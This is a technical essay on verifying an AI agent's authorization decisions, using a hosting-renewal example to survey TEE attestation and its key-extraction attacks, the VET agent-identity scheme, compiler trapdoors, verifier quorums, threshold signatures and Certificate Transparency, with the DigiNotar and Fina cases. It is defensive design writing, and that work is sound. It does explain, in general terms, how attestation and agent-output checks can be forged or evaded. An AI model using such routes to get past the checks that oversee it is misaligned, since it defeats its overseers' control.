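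Writing each policy as a circuit is laborious, and changing the rules can require recompiling the circuit. A zero-knowledge virtual machine avoids much of this work by running an ordinary program and producing a proof that it ran correctly. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses one to establish which program an agent is running. The agent's identifier is a cryptographic commitment to its code, so an altered program cannot produce a valid proof under the old identifier. An operator could likewise publish a commitment to its verifier's code. Users could then confirm that the published program produced a verdict and ran any revocation check it contains, though a bug in the program would still affect the result.

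### Letting the hardware vouch for the program

Such proofs require a lot of computation as the program grows. A method that requires less is to run the program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), this separates the party that runs the chip from the party that secures it and the party that controls the data. The chip can also sign an attestation of which code it ran.

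In the remote attestation architecture from Birkholz and colleagues, the attester is the party that produces evidence about itself. When the hosting provider wants to know what its verifier is running, the verifier's machine takes that role. It builds the evidence in layers. Code in read-only memory measures the startup program before letting it run. That program measures the operating system, which can then measure the verification software. The machine has to store or sign each measurement so that the measured layer cannot alter it later.

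An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the machine's ability to measure and sign. A reference value provider supplies the values expected of sound software. A second verifier compares the evidence with these values under its own policy and sends the result to the hosting provider, which decides whether to rely on the first verifier.

The provider could do this comparison itself, but many will not. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest*, a 2026 draft listed in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, says it is unrealistic to expect every relying party to appraise such complex evidence, and that they typically leave the work to a verifier. Hardware attestation therefore tends to bring back the intermediary that recomputation was supposed to remove. Anyone with the skill can still repeat the intermediary's comparison. If the software is open source and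 always compiles to the same file, they can also build it and check that its measurement matches.

This shows which program made the authorization decision, provided that the chip and its maker are sound, but it does not repeat the decision. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) describes this dependence in two widely used systems: Intel's TDX ultimately relies on Intel's supply chain and firmware, and AMD's SEV-SNP relies on AMD's security processor and key distribution.

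### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe in *TEE.fail* an attack they disclosed in October 2025. With physical access to a server, they extracted the secret keys that make its attestations credible. The equipment costs about $1,000, according to the blog Unmitigated Risk. Two attacks disclosed shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on machines with an older type of memory. SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail worked against the latest protections from both Intel and AMD. It also broke the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors, which depends on those protections.

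Researchers used a stolen key to forge an attestation. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, the forgery contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. They demonstrated the attack on a non-production system and a test network, and The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack.

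This result is a serious problem for recomputation. Many people could check the signature on a forged attestation, trace it back to Intel and conclude that it was valid. Repeating the check doesn't help when every checker relies on the same compromised trust root. An attacker might not need access to the verifier's own server, either. If relying parties accept any genuine chip of a given type, the attacker could extract a key from their own machine and use it to sign false statements about software running elsewhere.

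Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, meaning its products do not claim to resist them. AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigation, according to The Hacker News. This position makes sense for a company that keeps its servers in its own locked building. It is much less satisfactory for the hosting provider, which wanted attestation so that it would not have to trust the verifier's operator, because that operator has physical access to the servers.

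A fix is unlikely to come soon. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way current processors encrypt memory, which only new hardware can change. An earlier Intel design for consumer machines resisted this class of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its effect on performance. Software countermeasures exist, but the researchers expect them to be expensive.

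A provider can reduce the risk by accepting attestations only from particular machines. Birkholz and colleagues had already noted that possessing a device makes a number of attacks possible, so owners may want to run their own endorser and vouch only for devices they hold. *TEE Anchor* also proposes endorsement by an organization as a mitigation. Both arrangements limit which machines the provider accepts, but the provider has to trust whoever draws up the list.

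*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the secret seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors using software alone, without physical access. The makers' exclusion of physical attacks therefore does not cover this attack. The result suggests that a locked room would not have been enough to protect the keys, even if the provider trusted the people inside it.

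*Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* lists several known weaknesses of TEE hardware but argues that they should not prevent its use against research fraud. The argument is also somewhat persuasive for small transactions, since few criminals would break into a data center to obtain one $4,200 renewal. But a verifier's attestation protects every transaction that relies on it, so the reward for forging that attestation grows with the number of users.

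### Building an agent's identity from provable parts

In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) apply these methods to the agent itself. They are concerned that the operator of the machine running the agent can replace the model, alter what it reads, or write an answer and attribute it to the agent. They cite developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) treats an agent as a language model, called the core, and a set of tools. Each component has a prover that produces evidence of what the component did and a verifier that checks the evidence. An Agent Identity Document lists the components and what others need to check their proofs, such as public keys. The agent's identifier is a hash of this document, so replacing the listed model gives the agent a new identifier.

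To check an output, one reads the document, verifies the proof of each step, and confirms that the steps form one consistent history containing that output. Grigor and colleagues give a proof sketch that the combination is sound if each component's proofs are sound, but only against attackers that every component can withstand:

Adv(agent) = Adv(core) ∩ Adv(tool 1) ∩ Adv(tool 2) ∩ …

Adv is the class of attackers against which a proof holds. If the price feed depends on a vulnerable chip, an attacker who breaks the chip can falsify part of the agent's history, no matter how strong the proof for the language model is.

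Most companies use a model that runs on someone else's servers. In principle, the model's supplier could prove each computation, but this takes too much computation to be practical for large models. Grigor and colleagues cite a proving time of about 15 seconds for one step of a network with 61,000 parameters, roughly a million times fewer than a modern language model has. The supplier would also have to change its service to provide the proofs.

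They use Web Proofs instead, which require no change by the supplier. A third party, the notary, helps set up and run the encrypted connection between the agent's machine and the supplier's server. Neither the agent's machine nor the notary can complete the session alone, and the notary never sees the readable text. At the end, the notary signs a commitment to the transcript. The agent's operator can then reveal the model's answer while hiding its password for the service, and anyone can check the revealed part against the commitment.

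A faster option sends the traffic through a proxy inside a trusted execution environment. The proxy must handle the text in readable form, so a hardware failure could expose it. Grigor and colleagues measured both methods with 500-byte requests and answers of about 1,000 bytes. The table shows the average time per message in seconds.

| Model | Direct call | Hardware proxy | Web Proof, 1st message | Web Proof, 32nd message |
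|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |

Grigor and colleagues say that a call with Web Proofs typically takes less than three times as long as a direct call. That was true of the first message with every model, but by the 32nd message four of the five models were over that limit, and the smallest model took almost eight times as long. The delay grows because each request sends the whole conversation again, so the notary has a longer transcript to process. The later ratios may be somewhat too high because they use the time of a single short direct call as the baseline. Summarizing older messages would keep the transcript shorter.

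They then built a trading agent that uses both methods. It fetches public market data through the hardware proxy and uses Web Proofs to authenticate decisions from Claude Haiku 4.5. An authenticated decision took 5.8 seconds, compared with 4.2 when the model's traffic also went through the proxy. They accepted the delay because the requests to the model contained secrets.

When the model runs on another company's servers, a Web Proof shows only that those servers sent the answer. VET assumes the company behaved correctly. The proof would remain valid even if the company quietly substituted a cheaper model or altered the output. The notary must also be honest, because anyone with its signing key could invent a conversation. Grigor and colleagues suggest dividing the notary's work among several organizations or running it in protected hardware. In their test, the hardware option lengthened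 a 32-message session by about 12%.

The agent's operator can also delay an answer, present an old one as new, or ask the model repeatedly and publish only the answer it likes. VET does not currently protect against replayed proofs. A provider that received a valid VET proof with a renewal request would know that the declared agent had produced the request at some point, but would still have to establish that the company had authorized the request.

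### Compilers and the software that checks

All of these methods rely on software to do the checking, and a compiler has to translate that software's source code into a program that a machine can run. Paul Karger and Roger Schell warned in *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974), a US Air Force study of an early shared operating system, that a compiler could insert a trapdoor. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, extended this idea in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

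Thompson first described a compiler that recognizes the source code of the login program and adds a secret password to the compiled program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would find the trick, so he added a second one, which makes the compiler recognize its own source code and insert both tricks into the new compiler. After compiling this version once, an attacker can delete the tricks from the source. The corrupted compiler will keep producing corrupted compilers from the clean source code, so inspecting that code won't reveal the attack.

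The same attack would work on a recomputable verdict. A corrupted compiler could recognize the evaluator's source code and make the compiled program allow every request from one particular agent. The provider, the company and the auditor could each download the published code, read it carefully, compile it with that compiler and get the same false "allow". The software that verifies a zero-knowledge proof or an attestation is also vulnerable.

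David A. Wheeler described an answer in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). To check a suspect compiler, A, whose source code is available, one first compiles that source code with an unrelated compiler, B. The result probably won't match A byte for byte, because B translates code differently, but it should behave as A's source code prescribes. One then uses this new compiler to compile A's source code again. If A contains no hidden changes, was built from that source code, and always produces the same output from the same input, the second result should be identical to A. A difference means that something in A does not come from its source code, or that one of the other conditions does not hold.

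In his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler formally proved the method. He applied it to GCC, a large and widely used compiler, and used it to expose a small Lisp compiler that had been deliberately corrupted. A match shows that the program corresponds to its source code, but someone still has to read the source code to check that it is harmless.

Compiler B can contain bugs, and even trapdoors, as long as none of them affects this compilation in the same way as A's. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt both compilers to escape detection, and the method offers no protection if both share the same hidden flaw.

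## Several verifiers that must agree

A quorum applies the idea behind Wheeler's two compilers to verifiers. The hosting provider could send the renewal request to three verifiers, each run by a different organization, and renew the contract only if at least two sign an "allow".

If the provider requires two verifiers to agree, no single compromise is enough to authorize an action. A thief with one verifier's key could sign a false "allow", but would also have to break into a second organization, with different staff and machines, before the first noticed the theft and replaced its key. This protects the provider even when it doesn't know that a verifier is compromised. A split vote also gives the provider a reason to investigate, which a lone verifier's false "allow" does not.

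A quorum can also help when outsiders cannot rerun a verifier's check because it relies on information the verifier cannot publish, such as fraud reports about other customers. Outsiders can still compare its verdict with those of other verifiers. If a quorum requires only two of three verifiers, it can also keep answering while the third is offline or installing an update.

### The arithmetic of a panel

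Suppose each verifier wrongly allows 1% of unauthorized requests and wrongly refuses 2% of authorized ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one verifier makes a mistake by another no more likely. If two of three must agree, an unauthorized request gets through when exactly two verifiers err or when all three do:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03%.

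If all three must agree, the rate falls to 0.01³, or one in a million. However, requiring all three to agree also means refusing more authorized requests. The two-of-three rule refuses an authorized request only when at least two verifiers wrongly refuse it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12%. Under the unanimous rule, a single wrong refusal is enough, so the probability is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%.

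| Rule | Unauthorized requests allowed | Authorized requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 1% | 2% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| Three of three | 0.0001% | 5.9% |
| Three of five | 0.001% | 0.008% |

The two-of-three rule produces fewer false accepts and fewer false rejects than a single verifier. Requiring unanimity almost eliminates false accepts but nearly triples the single verifier's false rejects. Out of 10,000 authorized renewals, it would refuse about 588, compared with 12 under the two-of-three rule. Unanimity is a poor choice for renewing a $4,200 hosting contract if a refusal takes the company's website offline. It might be a good choice for deleting the company's backups, because nobody can undo the deletion and it can usually wait for a person to look into a refusal.

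All of these figures depend on the verifiers making errors independently. If the verifiers tend to make the same mistakes, the panels' false-accept rates will be higher.

### Tolerating *f* compromised verifiers

An error rate measures how often a verifier makes mistakes, but it is little help in predicting the effect of an attack, because an attacker can choose the request on which a compromised verifier gives a false answer. Designers therefore usually set a number *f* and require the panel to work as long as no more than *f* of its members are compromised, whatever those members do, including staying silent, colluding, or giving different answers to different people.

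If at most *f* verifiers are compromised, the provider needs *f* + 1 signatures to accept a simple claim, so that at least one comes from a sound verifier that checked the request. The panel needs 2*f* + 1 members so that *f* + 1 sound verifiers can still sign if the compromised ones refuse to answer. Tolerating one compromised verifier takes two signatures from a panel of three, and tolerating two takes three from a panel of five.

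This reasoning assumes that a sound verifier can reach the right answer alone. It can if the request contains everything that matters, such as a signed grant with fixed terms, but it may not if the answer depends on something that changes.

Suppose the company cuts its agent's limit from $5,000 to $2,000 and sends the change to verifiers A, B and C. An attacker controls C. A and C confirm the new limit, but the message to B is delayed. With two of three confirmations, the company assumes the new limit is in force. The agent then asks for its $4,200 renewal. B is sound but still has the old limit, so it allows the renewal, and the attacker has C allow it too. The provider now has its two signatures, one of them from B, whose signature was supposed to be the safeguard.

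To prevent this, the group that confirms a change and the group that later approves a request must have at least one sound verifier in common. With *n* verifiers, nobody can insist on more than *n* − *f* answers, because the other *f* may never arrive. Two groups of that size share at least *n* − 2*f* members, of which up to *f* may be compromised. The panel therefore needs

*n* − 2*f* ≥ *f* + 1, which means *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

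For *f* = 1, there are four verifiers, and three must agree. If A, B and a compromised D have confirmed the $2,000 limit, only C and D might still approve the $4,200 renewal, which needs three signatures.

The same overlap can enforce a yearly spending cap. Any two groups of three verifiers share a sound member, so if the agent requests two renewals at once from different providers, that member will count the first before it considers the second. The verifiers can therefore keep a running total without a central authority, contrary to what the case for a single verifier suggested, but this takes more verifiers and more messages between them.

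The 3*f* + 1 bound applies when nobody can tell a slow verifier from a silent one. Fewer verifiers can be enough if signed messages always arrive within a known time. If verifiers may crash but never give false answers, 2*f* + 1 is enough even for changing information, because any two majorities share at least one verifier.

### A signing key that nobody holds

A provider that polls three verifiers ordinarily stores three public keys and checks each verifier's signature. With a threshold signature, it stores one public key and checks one signature, which the verifiers can produce only if enough of them take part. Each verifier holds a share of the private key, and nobody holds the whole key.

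For a two-of-three rule, the shares can be points on a straight line. Let the private key be *k* and let *a* be a random slope:

*s*(*x*) = *k* + *ax*.

The verifiers receive *s*(1), *s*(2) and *s*(3). Any two points determine the line and therefore the key; for example, *k* = 2*s*(1) − *s*(2). One point reveals nothing about the key, because for every possible *k* there is a slope that fits. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number. A rule that requires three verifiers uses a parabola instead of a line, because a parabola takes three points to determine.

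Each verifier uses its share of the key to produce a partial signature on the verdict, without putting the key back together. In suitable signature schemes, anyone can combine two partial signatures into a complete one with similar arithmetic. An intruder who controls one verifier's software can therefore produce only a partial signature on a false "allow".

If one party generated the key and distributed the shares, it may have kept a copy of the key. The verifiers can avoid this by generating the shares jointly, so that the complete key never exists on any machine.

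The combined signature often does not show which verifiers took part. If the company later proves that the renewal was unauthorized, the provider may not know which two verifiers to hold responsible. Separate signatures take more work to check, but they identify the signers, so they are probably better when disputes are likely.

### Checking a website from several places

Certificate authorities already use a quorum of checks on a large scale. They sign the certificates that tie a website's name to a public key, and browsers rely on those certificates to recognize the genuine site. Before signing, an authority must confirm that the applicant controls the domain name. *Multi-Perspective Validation Improves Domain Validation Security* (Aas, McCarney and Shoemaker, 2020) explains that the authority typically asks the applicant to place a file or token at a particular location for the domain,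 then looks for it there.

An attacker can defeat this check by diverting the authority's traffic. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach, and BGP messages are unsigned. The attacker's network announces the website's addresses as its own, and some other networks accept the announcement. If the authority's request passes through one of them, it reaches the attacker's server, where the authority finds the token and issues the attacker a certificate for someone else's website. Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues report in *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?* that the first known attacks of this kind came in 2022, when the attackers stole cryptocurrency worth millions of dollars.

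Many of these false announcements mislead only part of the Internet, so an authority can repeat the check from distant places. Any check that takes an unaffected route will reach the real server and find no token. Let's Encrypt, the largest web certificate authority, introduced such checks in February 2020, and Aas and colleagues believed it was the first to do so at scale. The CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and browser makers, made them compulsory with *Ballot SC067v3* (2024). All 22 authorities and all the browser makers that voted were in favor.

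The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* gradually raise the number of remote vantage points that certificate authorities must use. Authorities had to use two from March 2025, although for the first six months they could issue a certificate even if the results disagreed. The minimum rose to three in March 2026 and four in June, and it will rise to five on December 15, 2026. If an authority uses two to five remote vantage points, one may fail to confirm the result. If it uses six or more, two may fail. With the current minimum of four, a certificate needs the authority's primary check and at least three remote confirmations.

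The rules also try to keep the vantage points from being misled together. They must be at least 500 kilometers apart, and those that confirm the result must lie in at least two of the regions served by the Internet's address registries. Vantage points may not share a cache of domain-name lookups, because an attacker who corrupted the cache through one would mislead the others too.

Cimaszewski and colleagues estimated how much the checks help by simulating attacks on Let's Encrypt's customers. They collected lookup data on about a million domains and modeled attacks from 1,000 sampled networks. They measured each domain's resilience, the share of the Internet's networks that could not use this kind of attack to obtain a false certificate for it. Median resilience was 76% with one vantage point and 88% with the several that Let's Encrypt was using. Adding two more in different cloud providers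 would raise it to over 97%. Requiring every existing vantage point to agree would alone raise it to 96.5%, and doing both would raise it above 99%.

The simulation largely leaves out attacks that announce a smaller, more specific block of addresses. Networks use the more specific route, so these announcements usually spread across the whole Internet and can mislead every vantage point at once. Cimaszewski and colleagues argue that network operators can detect or filter such attacks by other means.

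They also assume that the authority and all of its vantage points are honest. The authority controls the vantage points, counts their results and signs the certificate, so a dishonest authority could ignore the results. Multi-perspective checking therefore protects against false inputs only if the verifier itself is sound. An agent's verifier could use the same method when it looks up the company's revocation list over the Internet, for instance, because a diverted route might lead it to an old copy that still shows the grant as valid.

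### A quorum of signed evidence

In *Beyond Centralized Policy Decision Points*, Nazir, Rehmani and colleagues (2026) divide the authorization decision among several nodes. Their design, SPEAR-Q, protects data that carries a "sticky policy", a set of access rules that stays attached as the data moves between organizations. They tested it with medical records. Their sample policy lets a doctor read an MRI record in the hospital between 8:00 and 18:00 if consent is valid and the user's risk score is at most 0.60.

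A request goes through the following steps:

1. A gateway attaches the signed policy to the request and forwards both to the nodes. It has no vote.
2. Each node checks the issuer's signature on the policy and confirms that the version matches the one it has stored. A node with a different version does not take part.
3. The node uses its own records to test the policy's conditions, the context and the consent, and compares the user's risk score with the threshold. It permits the request only if all four tests succeed. If it lacks any of the information, it produces no evidence.
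4. The node signs a record of the request, the policy version, the results of the tests, its decision and the time, together with a single-use number.
5. A component called the resource verifier discards records that are malformed, duplicated, too old, wrongly signed or tied to another request or policy. It also recalculates each decision from the recorded results and discards any record in which the two disagree.
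6. If a majority of all the nodes have permitted the request, the resource verifier stores the outcome in a shared log and issues a certificate. The organization holding the data checks the certificate and releases the record.

The recalculation in step 5 catches a node that records a failed consent check but still permits the request. The design also needs the quorum because the recalculation cannot catch a node that falsely records valid consent.

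An action requires ⌊*N*/2⌋ + 1 permits, where *N* is the number of nodes in the panel and the brackets mean rounding down. A panel of seven needs four permits even if only three nodes answer. If the rule required only a majority of the nodes that answered, an attacker with one compromised node could cut off the other six and approve the action with that node alone. With a fixed threshold, cutting off nodes can only produce a denial.

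The drawback is that an outage looks like a refusal. The resource verifier does not count missing or discarded evidence as a vote to deny, but it returns "deny" whenever there are too few permits. Li and Xia's separate "uncertain" outcome would let the relying party tell the two apart.

Nazir and colleagues ran the design on separate machines in a cybersecurity test facility. All 9,000 requests in the performance tests finished without an error or a timeout, but larger panels were slower, especially under load.

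| Nodes | Permits needed | Mean time, one request at a time | Mean time, 100 at once | Peak requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 20 ms | 812 ms | 142 |
| 5 | 3 | 23 ms | 1,196 ms | 105 |
| 7 | 4 | 30 ms | 1,716 ms | 82 |

Counting the votes took almost no time. Most of the delay under load came from waiting for evidence and from updating the risk score that each node keeps for each user. The researchers did not test a comparable system with one central decision point, so the figures do not show how much of the delay comes from using a quorum. All the machines were on one isolated network, and nodes in different countries would take longer to respond.

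In the security tests, up to three of the seven nodes signed false permits while the sound nodes denied the request. The system denied the request every time. It also denied every request when three or fewer nodes could be reached. These results show that the software applies its threshold correctly, but they don't measure how hard it would be to compromise four nodes. Nazir and colleagues claim no protection once an attacker has compromised that many.

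The published algorithm may also be weaker than that limit suggests when the policy changes. A new policy takes effect once four of seven nodes report that they have applied it. Suppose one of those four is compromised and the three nodes outside that group are still out of date. An attacker on the network replaces the policy in a request with the old one, which still has a valid signature. The three outdated nodes could permit the request under the old rules, and the compromised node would supply the fourth permit. The 3*f* + 1 bound addresses this problem.

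According to the paper's text, the resource verifier checks that evidence carries the active policy version, which would stop this attack. But the printed algorithm compares the evidence only with the policy that came with the request. None of the reported tests combines an old policy with a compromised node. In the test of policy changes, the last node caught up about 6 milliseconds after the new policy took effect, but an attacker who could delay messages might make that delay much longer.

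SPEAR-Q also uses Raft, a method for keeping copies of a log consistent, to order policy changes and outcomes. For this ordering, Nazir and colleagues consider only crashes and communication faults. They describe a related medical-data system by Alshahrani and colleagues that makes fewer assumptions about its nodes. It requires 2*f* + 1 signed votes from validators, using a method designed to tolerate members that send false messages.

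### Who counts the votes

Nazir and colleagues list three parties that they assume are completely trustworthy: the policy issuer, the resource verifier and the organization that holds the data. Adding nodes cannot correct a mistake in the issuer's policy, because every node applies the same policy.

Trust in the resource verifier is harder to justify, because the design was meant to remove the central decision-maker. Nazir and colleagues say that this component has no vote and cannot supply missing evidence, but that is true only while its software follows the rules. The organization holding the data checks the resource verifier's certificate, not the nodes' signatures, so an intruder who controlled the resource verifier could issue a certificate for a request that all seven nodes had denied, and the organization would release the record. Critics can object that such a quorum only moves the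 single point of compromise from the party that decides on requests to the one that counts the nodes' votes.

The relying party can avoid this by counting the votes itself. In SPEAR-Q, the nodes already sign their evidence, so the certificate could include the signed records, and the organization holding the data could check them before releasing anything. In the hosting example, the provider would store the verifiers' public keys and check that the renewal has valid signatures from at least two different verifiers. A service that collected the signatures could lose or delay them, but it could not forge one. A threshold signature would simplify the provider's check, because it can be produced only if enough verifiers take part.

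This reply addresses the counting, but the provider still needs a correct list of verifiers and a correct threshold. If the rule requires two signatures, anyone who can edit the list can add two verifiers of their own and satisfy the rule with those alone. If the company supplies the list, it could name three firms it owns, and the provider would again be relying on the company's word. The provider therefore has to choose the verifiers itself or agree on them with the company beforehand, and it should protect the list as carefully as it would a single verifier's public key.

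## Public records and audits of the verifier

A provider that chooses its own verifiers needs reason to think they are careful and a way to find out when they are not. It could require each verifier to enter its verdicts in a public record and admit outside auditors, then drop any verifier that proves careless or dishonest. The provider would still act on the verifier's decisions, but a verifier that cannot hide its verdicts, and that will lose customers if they stop trusting it, has a strong reason to judge correctly.

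Suppose an operator could gain *g* by selling a false "allow" or skipping an expensive check. Let *p* be the probability that somebody notices, *q* the probability that relying parties then drop the verifier, and *V* the value of the business it would lose. Honesty pays if

*p* × *q* × *V* > *g*.

If the business is worth $2 million and both probabilities are 50%, the expected loss is $500,000, far more than anyone would pay for a false verdict on a $4,200 renewal. A thief who steals the verifier's key has no reputation to lose, but the operator's own reputation gives it a reason to guard the key.

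This approach can also expose false verdicts that outsiders cannot recompute because the evidence is confidential. If the company finds an "allow" for a renewal its agent never requested, it knows something went wrong without seeing the verifier's evidence. Public records and audits can increase *p*, while *q* depends on how willing relying parties are to go without the verifier. The web's certificate authorities have worked under this kind of scrutiny for more than a decade.

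### DigiNotar and the public logs

In 2011, a certificate authority could issue a certificate for someone else's website without the owner finding out. That year an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Unmitigated Risk (2025) reports that some were for Google and that attackers used them to spy on Iranian users. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July but did not announce it. The public found out in late August, after a user in Iran reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of the keys that Google's real certificates could use. All the major browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and the company collapsed.

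According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the attack prompted the introduction of Certificate Transparency. This system aims to make false certificates visible after an authority issues them, and does not directly prevent them. It works as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a nearly final version to several public logs, which different organizations operate.
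2. Each log operator returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to the log within a set time.
3. The authority issues the certificate, and the website presents it to browsers along with the timestamps.
4. Many browsers reject the certificate unless it comes with timestamps from at least two logs.
5. Programs called monitors read the new entries and alert domain owners to certificates in their names. An owner who did not request one can raise the alarm.

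The logs are append-only, so operators may add entries but may not change or remove them. Outsiders can check this because each log is organized as a Merkle tree.

### An inclusion proof with four entries

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, and with a good one nobody knows how to find two inputs that give the same value. In a Merkle tree, the operator hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results together in pairs until one value, the root, is left. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time.

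Suppose a log contains four of a verifier's verdicts, and the third is the "allow" for the company's renewal. Real logs use the hash function SHA-256, but a toy rule keeps the numbers small: combine a left value *x* and a right value *y* by taking the remainder of 3*x* + 5*y* after division by 97. If the four entries have the hashes 12, 47, 31 and 60, the operator calculates:

- left pair: 3 × 12 + 5 × 47 = 271, remainder 77
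- right pair: 3 × 31 + 5 × 60 = 393, remainder 5
- root: 3 × 77 + 5 × 5 = 256, remainder 62

The operator signs and publishes the root, 62. To show the provider that the log contains the renewal verdict, it sends an inclusion proof consisting of the values 60 and 77 and their positions in the tree. The provider hashes its own copy of the verdict and gets 31. It combines 31 with 60 to get 5, then combines 77 with 5 to get 62, which matches the signed root. If the log instead had a "deny" with the hash 33 in third place, the root would be 92 and the provider's result would not match.

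The provider needed only two values from the log and did not have to see the other three verdicts. The proof stays short as the log grows. For a log with a million entries, it needs about 20 hashes. The toy rule would be easy to cheat because anyone can find other numbers that lead to 62.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries to the log. When the log had two entries, its root was 77. A monitor that saved this value can later ask for proof that the four-entry log begins with the same two entries. The operator sends the value 5, and the monitor combines 77 with 5 to get 62, the new root. If the operator had changed either old entry, the result would not match the new root. For most other log sizes, the proof needs more values, which the monitor uses to rebuild both the old root and the new one.

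### Showing different people different histories

A dishonest operator could keep two trees, showing the provider the one with root 62, which contains the "allow", and the company the one with root 92, which contains the "deny". Each tree would produce valid inclusion and consistency proofs, so neither party would notice anything wrong by checking the tree it was shown.

To detect the deception, the provider and the company have to compare roots. Two different signed roots for a log of the same size prove to anyone who sees them that the operator cheated. If one copy has more entries than the other, they can ask the operator for a consistency proof between the two roots, which it cannot produce. A browser that checks only the timestamps on a certificate does not make this comparison. It would also not detect that a log operator had signed a timestamp but never added the certificate.

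Certificate Transparency separates certificate authorities from the logs and has browsers require timestamps from more than one log. An attacker with a stolen authority key would then need help from at least two log operators to keep a false certificate out of public view. A verifier that ran the only log of its own verdicts could hide a false verdict without help, so its customers should insist on logs that other organizations operate.

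### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a public service at the address 1.1.1.1 that translates website names into numerical addresses. Devices that connect to it over an encrypted link check a certificate for 1.1.1.1 to confirm they have reached the real service. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for this address without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it was testing its systems and someone had entered the addresses incorrectly.

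Fina revoked five of the twelve certificates within about half an hour, but the other seven remained valid for 9 to 102 days. The first public report that Cloudflare lists appeared on the forum Hacker News on September 1, 2025. Over the next two days, Cloudflare's staff misjudged two private reports. They began investigating only after *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), a message to a public mailing list, identified three certificates that were still valid.

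All twelve certificates were in the public logs, and Cloudflare operates both a log and a monitoring service that warns its customers about false certificates. It gives three reasons for missing certificates issued for its own address:

- The monitoring system did not send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses.
- Cloudflare had not set up good enough filters, and it had too many names and certificates for its staff to review the alerts by hand.
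- Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not turned them on for all of its domains.

Microsoft's root store, the list of authorities that Windows trusts, included Fina by default, as did an EU trust service provider. The default lists of Android, Apple, Mozilla and Chrome did not. To exploit a certificate, an attacker would have needed its private key, a victim whose device trusted Fina, and a way to intercept the victim's traffic.

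Cloudflare found no evidence that this happened, but it could not rule it out. Fina said that the private keys had never left its controlled environment and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify either claim. Cloudflare found no sign in historical routing records that anyone had diverted traffic for 1.1.1.1. But it probably could not have detected an attacker between a user and the service, for example on the user's local network.

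The logs did not prevent the certificates from being issued or alert the company that most needed to know. It was also partly luck that the certificates were logged at all. Browsers require logging, but most of the programs that connect to services like 1.1.1.1 do not, so they would have accepted the certificates even if Fina had not logged them.

But once people started looking, the logs were very useful. Cloudflare had an initial list of nine certificates within 15 minutes of declaring an incident. Microsoft began blocking them the same day, and Fina had revoked the rest by the next morning. Contributors to Zhang's thread, who did not work for Fina and needed no permission to inspect its certificates, also found others that looked faulty, including one for an address assigned to Oracle and several for private network addresses.

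### What a log of verdicts would need

The Fina case suggests how a log of verdicts might fail. Providers would have to refuse any verdict that lacked proof of logging, because otherwise someone who stole the verifier's key could keep a false "allow" out of the log. The company using the agent would also have to read the entries about itself. It could automatically compare each logged "allow" with its own list of requests, which would probably produce less noise than Cloudflare's alerts. The comparison would not catch a request that someone had tricked the agent into making, because that request would also be on the company's list.

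Privacy is harder to protect for verdicts than for certificates, which websites already show to every visitor. A public log of verdicts could reveal the company's suppliers and how much it spends with each. The operator could publish only a hash of each verdict, but then the company could not search the log for its own name and would miss a false verdict it had never seen. Each entry could instead carry a code that only the company and its providers recognize, but every provider would have to check the code before acting.

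A log records only what the verifier signed, even if everyone reads it. An entry with a valid inclusion proof can still be a wrong verdict, and the provider may have renewed the contract before anyone notices. The log also doesn't show how the operator stores its keys, who can change its rules, or what its code does when a revocation lookup fails. An auditor with access to the operator's systems can examine these.

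### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Fina's auditors had not prevented the problem either. Unmitigated Risk says that auditors of Entrust, another authority, are supposed to examine about 3% of its certificates, and that authorities choose the samples themselves. According to the blog, Fina's auditors probably missed the certificates, since enough audits should eventually have included at least one. But a random 3% sample would have about a 69% chance (0.97¹²) of including none of the twelve, so a single careful audit could easily have missed them. Small samples are hard to justify when an auditor can review the entire public log by computer.

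According to the blog, many bodies that assess authorities under EU rules are general IT auditors with little specialist knowledge. Better training might fix that, but auditors would still have a conflict of interest when the operators they assess hire them. An auditor who reports serious faults may lose the client to a more lenient competitor.

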